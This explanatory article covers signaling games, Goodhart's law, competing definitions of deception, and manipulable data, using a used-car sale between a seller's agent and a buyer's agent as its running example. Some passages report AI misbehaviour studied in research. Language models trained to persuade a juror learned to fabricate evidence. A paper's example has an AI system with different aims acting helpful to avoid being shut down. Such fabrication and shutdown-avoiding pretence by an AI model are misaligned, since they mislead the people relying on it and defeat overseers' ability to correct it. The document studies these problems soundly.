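# Deception and distorted information between agents with different interests

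## What does it mean for one agent to shape what another believes?

Strategic communication is the passing of information between agents that want different things. An agent is anything that has aims and acts on its beliefs, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Whoever supplies the information behind those beliefs can influence what the agent does, and a supplier with aims of its own may exaggerate, leave things out or lie. The first formal models date from the 1970s. The economist Michael Spence asked why an able worker would buy education that an employer values only as a sign of ability. The biologist Amotz Zahavi asked why strong animals grow ornaments that handicap them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the theory that economists built on such questions in the following decades. The theory also applies to computer programs, which have since begun to haggle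 over prices and give advice.

### The seller's agent and the buyer's agent

Suppose two agents handle the sale of a used car, one for the seller and one for the buyer. The car's quality is between 0 (scrap) and 1 (as good as new), and money is measured in units that make the car's value to the buyer equal to its quality. Only the seller's agent knows the quality, but the buyer's agent has to decide what to pay. The buyer's agent wants to pay what the car is worth, while the seller's agent wants it to pay as much as possible.

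In Sobel's terms, the seller's agent is the sender and the buyer's agent is the receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, here the car's quality, which is called the sender's type. The sender sends a message, the receiver takes an action (it pays a price), and the game ends. How well each of them does can depend on the type, the message and the action. The receiver's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to each possible type. Its beliefs before any message arrives are called its prior, and it can revise them once it gets a message. The sender can change the receiver's beliefs without changing the car.

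Bayes' rule tells a receiver how to revise such beliefs. For example, a buyer's agent might be considering one of a hundred cars, of which fifty are good, with quality 0.8, and fifty are poor, with quality 0.2. Before it hears anything about the car, it puts the chance that the car is good at 0.5 and estimates its quality at 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2. It knows from long experience that sellers' agents call a good car "excellent" nine times in ten and a poor one three times in ten. If the seller's agent calls this car excellent, the same would be expected for 45 of the good cars and 15 of the poor ones, so the chance that this one is good rises to 45/60, or 0.75, and the estimate of its quality rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the seller's agent had not called it excellent, the chance would have fallen to 5/40 and the estimate to 0.275.

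The sellers of good cars bear the cost of the other sellers' exaggeration. The 15 poor cars that pass as excellent sell for 0.45 more than they are worth, 6.75 in total. The 45 good cars sell for 0.15 less than they are worth, also 6.75 in total, so buyers break even over the batch.

All of this depends on the rates of nine in ten and three in ten, which the sellers' agents can change. If using the word costs nothing and raises the price from 0.275 to 0.65, every seller's agent will use it every time. All hundred cars will then be called "excellent", and the word will carry no information. A buyer's agent that keeps paying 0.65 will lose an average of 0.15 per car, so it should go back to paying 0.5.

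So the first arrangement was not an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The second arrangement, in which every seller's agent says "excellent" and the buyer's agent pays 0.5 whatever it hears, is an equilibrium. Sobel states the general conditions. Each type of sender uses only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver takes the best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how senders actually behave. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver should believe after a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, which is one reason these games tend to have many equilibria.

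All types send the same message here, so the receiver learns nothing. Economists call this pooling. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, and the receiver can work out the type completely. Many equilibria fall between the two.

### Goodhart's law

The buyer's agent cannot see quality, so it relies on things it can see, such as the mileage, an inspection score or the seller's word. Each of these is a proxy, something observable that a decision-maker uses in place of what it cares about. The best-known warning about proxies comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy.

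In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do so. They set targets for the quantity of money instead, and each bank chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of those years explain some of that. But Goodhart recalled, in a piece that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target,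 it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's original claim is narrower than the slogan. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that it concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The figures on money and income had been read correctly, but people would behave differently once a central bank used them to guide policy.

People have since applied the law well beyond central banking, and they use its name for several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four of them. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed, since nobody had set that out formally.

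The **regressional** problem is that selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose a car's inspection score equals its quality plus an error, both roughly normally distributed with the same spread, and the average car has a quality and a score of 0.5. A buyer's agent that picks a car with a score of 0.9 should expect a quality of about 0.7, because on average half of the score's excess over 0.5 is error.

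*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule supplies the discount. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the estimate but the agent may still choose the second-best car. It is also debatable whether this is Goodhart's law, because the score was imperfect before anyone relied on it and has not become worse since.

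How much harm the noise does depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of goal plus noise. With normally distributed noise, only a weak form of the law holds. If very large errors are common enough (the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores. A buyer's agent would then do better, on average, by choosing an option with a high score than the one with the highest.

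In the **extremal** case, the relationship holds in the range where people observed it and fails outside that range. Suppose the buyer's agent has learned from ordinary cars that low mileage goes with high quality. It then evaluates a twenty-year-old car with 500 miles on the clock, which has stood in a barn for two decades and has perished seals. More data on ordinary cars would not have helped, because it would not have covered cars like this one.

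In the **causal** case, the decision-maker itself acts on the proxy and so breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Careful owners wash their cars and also change the oil, so shine and quality go together. If the buyer's agent now insists that sellers wash every car before it will look at one, all the cars will shine, but their engines will be the same as before. This can happen even if everyone was right about how well shine used to predict quality, because careless owners now wash their cars too.

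In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own aims breaks the link between a proxy and what it stands for, because it knows the decision-maker relies on that proxy. For example, a seller who learns that buyers judge by shine may polish a wreck. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, the observation that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also include a case where the decision-maker creates the motive. In a story about colonial India, which may well be a legend, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

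A buyer's agent working alone with honest data can run into the first three variants. The fourth requires an opponent, who can exploit any of the first three by finding cars that errors make look better than they are, pushing a measure into a range where it fails, or acting on the proxy directly.

### An estimate is a proxy too

A proxy can be a belief as well as a gauge or a statistic. The buyer's agent can't observe quality directly, so it pays according to its estimate of quality. That estimate is a proxy, just as the mileage is. Since the seller receives the price, the seller's agent has reason to raise the estimate.

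Suppose new brakes would add 0.1 to the car's quality and cost 0.06, and the buyer's agent is a naive receiver, one that takes messages at face value and ignores the sender's motives. If the seller fits the brakes and the seller's agent reports it, the price goes up by 0.1 and the seller is 0.04 better off. If the agent reports new brakes that were never fitted, the price still goes up by 0.1 and the seller keeps all of it. False reports also do harm after the buyer's agent learns to distrust them. Once it refuses to pay more because of a report of new brakes, a seller who would have fitted real ones loses the reason to do so, and a repair worth more than it costs does not happen.

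Statistical prediction has the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who gain from a high predicted score and can, with some effort or expense, alter their own data. Other things equal, they make the largest changes to the items that the prediction weights most heavily.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in games from an existing dataset of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The evidence was a fixed list, so the prosecutor could change the juror's estimate but not the defendant's guilt. Against a sceptical juror whose estimate started at 0.1, the models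 made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six after it. Fabrications also rose in a task the models had not trained on, in which the seller of a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it.

Not every fabrication was deliberate. When Wei and colleagues showed the models their own claims, the models mistook some for real evidence. Rewarding a sender for moving the estimate favours any claim that moves it, whether or not the sender understands that the claim is unfounded. Only four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when a model trains against an imperfect automatic score, did not consider adversarial manipulation because its models were not capable enough for it.

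### Manheim's five failure modes

The four variants start from a single decision-maker and its measure. Several agents, each with its own measure and its own beliefs about the others, can fail in more ways. David Manheim first listed five of these in an online post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. He was unsure whether the list was complete or free of overlaps, drew his examples mostly from human affairs, and had not turned them into formal models. In a later version, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) adds toy models and calls the list conceptually complete, though most of its examples still involve only two parties.

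Two of the five can happen without ill will. *Accidental steering* happens when agents jointly change a system in ways that at least one of them did not foresee. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. *Coordination failure* is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible, as when scientists who would all benefit from each other's work spend their time competing for the same grants.

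In *goal co-option*, the opponent gets control of the system the victim runs on or relies on, and changes its goal, its outputs or the labels it learns from. This is hostile but has little to do with persuasion. A seller who broke into the buyer's agent and raised its spending limit would not need to convince it of anything.

The remaining two modes matter most for beliefs. In the first, *adversarial misalignment*, the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence events, and the opponent seeks out cases where that model does badly. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim chooses using a noisy measure of what it wants. The amount of noise varies from case to case, and only the opponent can see how much there is. The opponent steers the victim towards cases with high noise and low true value, so the readings the victim picks are high mostly because of noise. In the car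 trade, this would be a seller's agent that has noticed which makes of car the buyer's inspection misjudges and offers only bad cars of those makes.

Chess programs do something similar when they choose the openings that an opponent plays worst. In financial markets, a trader can buy a share to start its price moving, wait for others to read the movement as news and join in, and profit from the price changes that follow. Enron profited legally from electricity markets that set prices by a known method, because the owner of a power plant can move the price by choosing when to close the plant for maintenance. The closures and trades in these cases are real, but the victim is misled by its own assumption about why they happen.

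*Input spoofing and filtering* manipulates the evidence instead. Spoofing means manufacturing false evidence. For example, a trader posts orders that it intends to cancel at once, so that others see demand that does not exist. Manheim separates this from the earlier trading example because those trades were bona fide, while these orders are fake and illegal. A seller who reviews its own business under invented names is also spoofing.

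Filtering means hiding true evidence so that what remains gives a skewed picture. Large traders can do it by trading in private venues, where the rest of the market can't see them. A seller can do it by discouraging reviews from customers who are likely to be unhappy. If a seller has 100 customers, 60 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied, and persuades 30 of the dissatisfied ones not to post reviews while everyone else does, 86 per cent of the reviews will be favourable instead of 60 per cent, even though every review is honest. Agents can be expected to filter evidence when forging it is impossible or easy to detect.

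The boundaries between the five are not firm. For example, exploiting a quirk in the victim's goal counts as goal co-option in the post and as adversarial misalignment in the paper. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead sorts failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete. Our two agents would fall in the overlapping class, since both may want the sale and they disagree only about the price.

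### Three ways to distort a belief

Manheim's distinctions come down to three ways a sender can move a receiver's estimate away from the truth. It can make false statements, including forged evidence. For example, the seller's agent might claim that the brakes are new when they are not. It can also select among true statements, such as by sending photographs of the good side of the car and none of the rust. Or it can alter the thing that the receiver measures. The seller might pour thick oil into a worn engine the night before the inspection so that it runs quietly for a day, and the inspector would correctly report a quiet engine. Whether all three count as deception depends on which of several definitions one uses.

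These methods call for different defences. Checking the facts exposes a false statement but not selection, where every stated fact is true and the receiver has to ask for what is missing. Neither defence detects the thick oil, because the report is accurate and the inspector has left nothing out. The buyer's agent would need a different test, or the same test repeated a week later.

A turned-back odometer belongs with the false statements, although it looks like a case of altering the thing measured. Even if nobody mentions mileage, the odometer shows the wrong figure. With the thick oil, the engine really is quiet, but its quietness is no longer a sign that it is healthy.

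The third method is the hardest to forbid because it includes changes the buyer has no reason to object to. A seller who fits new brakes before the inspection also alters what the inspector measures, but the car's quality improves along with its score.

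## When does a distorted message count as deception?

Calling a poor car "excellent" is a lie, but whether it deceives anyone depends on how the buyer's agent interprets the word. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) therefore defines lying by what the sender says, deception by what the receiver comes to believe, and damage by what the receiver then does.

### Lying, deception and damage

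A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false. If a car has quality 0.6, "the quality is above 0.5" is true but isn't the whole truth. This definition of lying doesn't depend on the sender's motives, but many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

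A message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs. In Sobel's formal definition, this means that the beliefs the actual message produces are a mixture of the beliefs the better message would have produced and beliefs that assign the truth zero probability.

A seller's agent can deceive a buyer's agent without lying. Suppose that cars have a quality of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all equally common, and the seller's agent has a car of quality 0.5. It could show an inspector's full grade, which would make the buyer's agent certain of 0.5, but it instead shows a genuine certificate that the car is not in the lowest grade. A buyer's agent that takes this at face value gives 0.5 and 0.8 an equal chance, so it estimates the quality at 0.65 and pays 0.15 too much.

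Deception can also happen without words. Thick oil in a worn engine has no accepted meaning, so it can't be a lie, but it leaves the buyer's agent with worse beliefs about the engine than ordinary oil would.

Lies need not deceive. If every seller's agent claims 0.1 more than the truth and every buyer's agent subtracts 0.1, the buyers' agents form correct beliefs even though every claim is false. A receiver that ignores messages can't be deceived by them either. When all hundred sellers' agents say "excellent" and the buyer's agent ignores them, fifty of the messages are lies, but the buyer's agent would have believed the same thing whatever they said.

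Sobel shows that a sender can deceive even a receiver that knows exactly how senders behave. Suppose again that fifty cars are good (0.8) and fifty are poor (0.2), and that calling a poor car excellent carries an expected penalty of 0.5. In one equilibrium, the agents for all the good cars and ten of the poor ones say "excellent". Five in six of the "excellent" cars are then good, so the buyer's agent pays 0.7 for them and 0.2 for the rest. The seller of a poor car ends up with 0.2 either way, because the penalty cancels out the higher price, and nobody gains by switching. The buyer's agent knows these rates exactly, but each of the ten lies still leads it to pay 0.7 for a car that it would have bought for 0.2 if the seller's agent had stayed silent.

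These ten lies are also damaging, which in Sobel's terms means that another message would have led the receiver to take an action that was better for the receiver. Deception is always damaging if two conditions hold. First, the better message would have made the receiver think the true state more likely and every other state less likely in the same proportion. Second, no action is best both under those beliefs and under the beliefs the receiver actually formed. When there are only two possible states, such as good and poor, any deceptive message meets the first condition.

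The result assumes that the receiver does what is best for it given its beliefs, so it doesn't cover someone who would react to the truth by harming themselves. Sobel allows that deceiving such a person may help them. Damage also doesn't occur in equilibrium when sender and receiver want exactly the same outcome, since the sender would pick the message that served both best.

Damage refers to a single occasion, so a receiver that is damaged by some messages may still be better off listening overall. In the equilibrium with ten lies, the buyer's agent misprices the hundred cars by a total of 10. If it ignored all messages and paid 0.5 for each car, the total would be 30.

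### The firefly puzzle

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to it. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack M. Davis asks whether the imitation is still deception once the males have adapted to it.

Suppose a forest has 200 places, of which 90 hold a mate, 10 hold a predator and 100 are empty. Every mate and every predator flashes. Before a male firefly sees a flash, his chance of finding a mate is 45 per cent and his chance of finding a predator is 5 per cent. He need not calculate these probabilities, which describe the odds to which natural selection has fitted his behaviour. When predators first start to imitate the flash, males still respond as if it always came from a mate. So when a predator flashes, the probability of a predator drops from 5 per cent to zero, which is plainly deception.

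After many generations, males respond as they should in a forest where 10 of every 100 flashes come from predators. A male that sees a flash now assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a mate and 10 per cent to a predator. Those probabilities are correct, and approaching may still be his best choice. But the flash has doubled his probability of a predator, from 5 to 10 per cent. So when a predator flashes, the male becomes more confident of the truth, even though he is still 90 per cent sure of something false. If a signal means whatever it makes more likely, the flash now means "a mate or a predator", and a predator that flashes is telling the truth.

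The philosopher Brian Skyrms would still call it deception. His definition, from the book *Signals* (2010), doesn't require the sender or receiver to have a mind, because he wants it to cover even bacteria. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them but harms the receiver. The predator's flash qualifies because it doubles the probability of a mate.

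Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, think Skyrms's definition is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two is also empty, so you now assign a higher probability to something false, but nobody has misled you. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, adds that the definition even labels some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

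Fallis and Lewis hold that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and that it deceives only if it also keeps being sent because it benefits the sender. They don't require the receiver to be harmed, because people tell white lies for the listener's good. Once the males have adapted, a flash rules out an empty place but leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged, much as lifting the cup did. Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator is then sneaky but not deceptive.

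But they don't think that knowing the odds always protects a receiver. In the car sale with ten lies, a buyer's agent that hears "excellent" about a poor car lowers its probability that the car is poor from 1/2 to 1/6, so it is misled even if it knows the rates. This happens because good cars are called "excellent" more often than poor ones, whereas mates and predators flash equally often.

Fallis and Lewis's verdict on the fireflies depends on how one measures accuracy, although they say that nothing in their argument does. If only the probability the male assigns to the truth counts, a predator's flash leaves him better informed. The Brier score, also common, adds up the squared errors in all his probabilities, so a higher score means he is less accurate. When a predator flashes, his score rises from 1.355 to 1.62, which makes him worse informed by this measure.

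The probability a receiver assigns to the truth can also be a poor guide to what the receiver will do. One commenter on Davis's post imagines someone looking for an object that may be to the north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and the rest want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker knows the witness may be hostile, so the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3 and the seeker walks the wrong way. The certificate has a similar effect in the car sale. The buyer's agent's initial estimate of 0.5 happened to be right, but it rose to 0.65 when the agent ruled out the lowest grade.

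Sobel avoids this problem by comparing a message with the other messages available rather than with what the receiver believed beforehand. Whether he counts the predator's flash as deceptive depends on what else the predator could have done. If it had a flash of its own that males recognised, imitating the mating flash is deceptive. If it could only stay dark, and males take darkness to mean an empty place, the mating flash is not deceptive, because darkness would have misled them more.

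Davis favours an explanation by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, which separates what a signal means from the information it carries. A signal gets its meaning from the cases in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and males both gain when the flash brings them together, so the flash means "a mate is here", and a predator that sends it sends a falsehood, no matter how many males expect it. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their view too, and in *Animal deception and the content of signals* they give a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

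The claim that a fully expected distortion no longer deceives is convincing when the receiver can undo the distortion in each message, for example by subtracting 0.1. It is much weaker for the firefly, which can allow for one false flash in ten but can't tell which one.

### Reading belief and intention from behaviour

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. This definition seems to require minds, so it is awkward to apply to computer programs. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep the traditional idea but define belief and intention by what agents do. They draw a game as a diagram of what affects what and what each agent can observe, which lets them work out how an agent would have acted if it had known more or if another agent had behaved differently.

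On one account, a sender deceives a receiver about a statement if the statement is false, the receiver believes it, the sender doesn't, and the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision. Here, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. It intends an outcome if it acted in order to get that outcome, and so would have acted differently if the outcome had already been guaranteed.

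The main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can hold its position or retreat, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it holds when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always holds and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by holding and would get 1 by retreating.

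The attacker therefore never attacks. It would do the same if it knew the defender was strong, but it would attack if it knew the defender was weak. By the behavioural test, then, it believes the defender is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten. A weak defender holds to prevent an attack, because if it were sure that none would come, it would retreat and get 3. It holds whether it is strong or weak, so by the same test it doesn't believe that it is strong. All the conditions are met, and the weak defender deceives the attacker. The attacker may know that one defender in ten is weak, but it still acts as if a 90 per cent chance were a certainty, as the firefly does.

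One can apply such tests to an AI system without settling whether it has an inner life, by changing what it observes or how others respond to it and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends, and that treating belief as all-or-nothing loses precision. In the car sale, for example, a buyer's agent that pays 0.7 for an "excellent" car isn't acting as though it knew the car was good, because then it would pay 0.8. By this test it doesn't believe the car is good, so the lie did not deceive it, even though it lost 0.5 as a result. If the same agent could only accept or refuse a fixed price of 0.6, it would accept, just as if it knew the car was good, and the same lie would count as deception.

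A year earlier, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. Roughly, a sender has this incentive if it gains from influencing a receiver's decision only because the receiver can't see some fact that would change the decision. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to share a human's aims or not, and it loses far more from being shut down than from acting against its own preferences. Both kinds of system therefore help the human, who would shut down the kind with different aims but can't tell them apart.

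### Three cases compared

All of these accounts agree that an expected exaggeration is not deceptive if the receiver can undo it. If the buyer's agent subtracts 0.1 from every claim and ends up with the truth, the claims deceive nobody, although they are still lies in Sobel's sense.

The definitions disagree about misleading omissions, such as showing the certificate in place of the full grade. Sobel calls this deception because the seller's agent could have shown the grade. Skyrms's definition also counts it, since the false grade of 0.8 becomes more likely and the seller gains at the buyer's expense. Under Fallis and Lewis's 2019 account, it is only withholding, because it only rules out a false possibility. Under Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, the answer again depends on whether the buyer's agent names a price or accepts a fixed one. Their earlier definition was meant to include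 omissions.

Ward and colleagues do not count an unintended false signal as deception. In one of their examples, a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. The sender did not intend the false belief that results. In another example, a tennis umpire who is right 99 per cent of the time sincerely makes a wrong call, and so shares the false belief it causes. Sobel also judges a message by what the sender believes, so the umpire neither lies nor deceives.

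Skyrms's account and Fallis and Lewis's don't depend on what the sender believes, so an honest mistake can become deception if it benefits the sender. Suppose a dealer's faulty gauges make cars look better than they are, and the dealer keeps the gauges because those cars sell well, without learning why. The false readings then persist because they benefit the dealer. Training can reinforce a language model's mistakes in the same way. The Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, were language models that mistook some of their own fabrications for real evidence. A model that acts on such a claim as though it were true doesn't deceive in Ward and colleagues' sense. But if training made the claim more common because it swayed the juror, the claim was no accident, and it counts as deception under Fallis and Lewis's account.

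## Why does a measure lose information once decisions depend on it?

A buyer's agent can correct for exaggeration if every seller exaggerates by the same amount, but not if the amount varies between sellers in ways the agent doesn't see. Frankel and Kartik (2021) build a model on this difference in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Their model covers the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law and gives the size of the loss and the best response to it.

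### Natural action and gaming ability

Suppose sellers can raise a car's inspection score without improving the car, for example with polish or thick oil. The model describes the sale with six symbols:

- x is the score that the buyer's agent sees.
- η (eta) is the natural action, which here means the score the car would get if nobody tried to influence it. In this example it equals the car's quality.
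- γ (gamma) is the seller's gaming ability. A seller has a high γ if it can raise the score cheaply, whether through skill, money or a lack of scruples.
- m is how easily anyone can manipulate this particular measure. It can also stand for how much is at stake.
- β (beta) is how strongly the price depends on the score.
- β₀ is a fixed amount that the buyer's agent adds to every price, or subtracts if it is negative.

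The buyer's agent first announces that it will pay βx + β₀ for a score of x, and it wants this payment to equal η. The seller then responds with a score of x = η + mβγ.

This response follows from an assumption about the seller's costs. Raising the score by d raises the price by βd. Suppose raising the score this much costs the seller d²/(2mγ), so that each further increase costs more than the last. The seller stops when the next small increase would cost as much as it adds to the price, which happens at d = mβγ.

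For example, suppose m is 1 and two sellers bring their cars to the same buyer's agent. One has a car of quality 0.7 and no gaming ability, and the other has a car of quality 0.5 and a gaming ability of 0.2. If β is 1, the second seller adds 0.2 to their car's score, and both cars score 0.7. If β is 0.5, the second seller adds 0.1, and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6. If the price doesn't depend on the score at all, the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, which are the true qualities.

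A larger β therefore makes the score a worse measure of a car's quality and a better measure of its seller's gaming ability, because the differences in gaming grow while the differences in quality stay the same. If quality and gaming ability are independent and vary equally, and m is 1, quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores and gaming ability accounts for the rest. Quality's share is 100 per cent when β is 0, 80 per cent when β is 0.5, 50 per cent when β is 1 and 20 per cent when β is 2.

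### What each rule loses

To keep the numbers simple, we can measure quality and price as differences from the average car, in units that give quality a variance of 1. We also assume that gaming ability has a variance of 1 and is independent of quality, and that m is 1. The buyer's agent sets β₀ so that its prices are right on average.

A car that is η better than average, from a seller whose gaming ability is γ above average, then scores η + βγ above average. The buyer's agent pays β times that, or βη + β²γ, so the price misses the quality by β²γ − (1 − β)η. The average squared miss is the buyer's loss:

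(1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² comes from responding too little to real quality, and β⁴ comes from paying for gaming. The loss from gaming rises steeply with β because a higher β makes sellers game more and also raises the payment for each point they add.

If the buyer's agent ignores the scores and pays the same price for every car, β is 0 and the loss is 1. Sellers then have no reason to game the scores, so the scores are perfectly accurate. Anyone who studied these scores would conclude that the price should rise one for one with the score, which Frankel and Kartik call the naive rule (β = 1). Once the agent adopts this rule, sellers start gaming the scores, and the loss is 0 + 1 = 1. The naive rule does no better than ignoring the scores, even though the agent has corrected for the average amount of gaming.

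The buyer's agent might notice its mistakes, collect new data and re-estimate how quality varies with the score. The estimated slope is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the rule in force when the sellers chose their scores. After β = 1, the agent finds a slope of 0.5. When it uses 0.5, the sellers game the score less and the next estimate is 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the estimates settle at about 0.68. At that point the estimated slope equals the rule that produced the data, and the loss is about 0.318. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point, and it is also an equilibrium.

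But (1 − β)² + β⁴ is smallest when β is about 0.59, not 0.68. The loss there is about 0.289. The re-estimating agent came close with 0.61, where the loss is 0.291, and then moved away because its new data made 0.73 look better.

| Rule | β | Loss from poor information | Loss from poor use of it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
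| Repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

### Why it helps to underuse the data

The table splits each loss into two parts. The first remains even if the buyer's agent makes the best possible estimate of quality from each score, because the score doesn't fully reveal quality. The second arises when the agent sets a price that differs from that estimate.

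At the fixed point, the agent uses its information perfectly, so a small change in β adds little loss from poor use. Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.65 raises that loss from 0 to 0.004, but the sellers game less, so the loss from poor information falls from 0.318 to 0.297. Each further reduction adds more loss from poor use than the one before it, and the total loss is lowest when β is 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed rule reacts less to the data than any fixed point with a positive β, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with quality.

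The improvement in the worked case is about 9 per cent of the loss. It can be much larger when the owners of the worst cars are the best at gaming the measure. A similar pattern is plausible among sellers, where those who cut corners on their products may also buy fake reviews. In extreme cases, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

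The buyer's agent can get this improvement only by committing to its rule in advance and keeping to it even when it would do better to depart from it. Suppose it has announced β = 0.59 and the sellers have chosen their scores accordingly. Those scores are now more reliable than before, so a car that scores one point above average is worth an estimated 0.74 more than the average car, but under the rule the agent pays only 0.59 more. Once the scores are in, the agent would therefore like to change its price. If the sellers expect it to do so, they will game their scores more from the start, and the agent will end up back at 0.68.

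Competition makes it harder still to keep to the rule. Rival buyers who use all the information in the score will offer 0.74 for the high-scoring car and get it. For a car one point below average, they will offer 0.74 less than the average price, while the committed agent offers only 0.59 less and so pays 0.15 too much. The committed agent therefore ends up buying only the cars it overprices. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admission tests. A search engine with a large market share can give less weight to the features of web pages that their owners can easily manipulate. But one bank among many would lose business by ignoring part of what it knows, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention, or even collusion, could make the decisions more accurate.

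### When manipulation destroys no information

In this model, the score loses information because sellers differ in their ability to game it. If every seller has a γ of 0.2 and β is 1, every score rises by 0.2, and the buyer's agent can set β₀ to −0.2 and pay exactly what each car is worth. Each seller still wastes 0.1 on polish, because the agent subtracts 0.2 from every score and a seller who stopped polishing alone would be paid 0.2 less than the car is worth.

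Sellers may also differ without making the score less informative, as long as those with better cars always find a high score easier to reach. Economists call this condition single crossing. Under it, the owner of a better car chooses a higher score than the owner of a worse one, so the buyer's agent can infer a car's quality from its score. Commitment can't improve accuracy here, because the agent already learns everything. Frankel and Kartik place most of the analysis in Hennessy and Goodhart's paper on machine learning in this category, since manipulation there mostly destroys no information once the statistician accounts for it.

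The condition fails when sellers differ in two ways and one number reflects both. A score of 0.7 may come from a good car or from a seller skilled at gaming, and the buyer's agent can't tell which from the score alone. Information can also disappear when everyone games equally but scores have a maximum. If scores can't exceed 1 and every seller adds 0.2 where it can, all cars with a quality of 0.8 or more score 1, and the agent can't tell them apart.

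### When gaming ability is worth knowing

The loss also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. A car's polish is no evidence of a good engine, but a student's preparation for an exam may be evidence about the student. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker that wants to match its decision to a mixture of natural action and gaming ability. When m is 1 and the two are independent, it should react less to the measure than at the fixed point only if gaming ability makes up less than about 38 per cent of the mixture. Above that share, it should react more than at the fixed point, because stronger incentives reveal more about the gaming ability it wants to measure.

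Brazil's federal universities switched from their own entrance exams to a national one, the ENEM, at different times between 2009 and 2017. Many final-year pupils took the ENEM even where universities had not yet adopted it, because it also measured the quality of their schools. Similar pupils therefore took the same exam with little at stake for them in some states and years, and with a place at a top university at stake in others. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) used these differences to test how results changed as universities adopted the exam.

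Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by about 10 per cent. Pupils at private schools that specialised in exam preparation made especially large gains, as one would expect if preparation is a form of gaming that only some families can afford. But the scores also became better predictors of staying at university and graduating, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. Prediction improved even among students on the same degree courses. Results for earnings were inconclusive because the wage data came too early in the students' careers.

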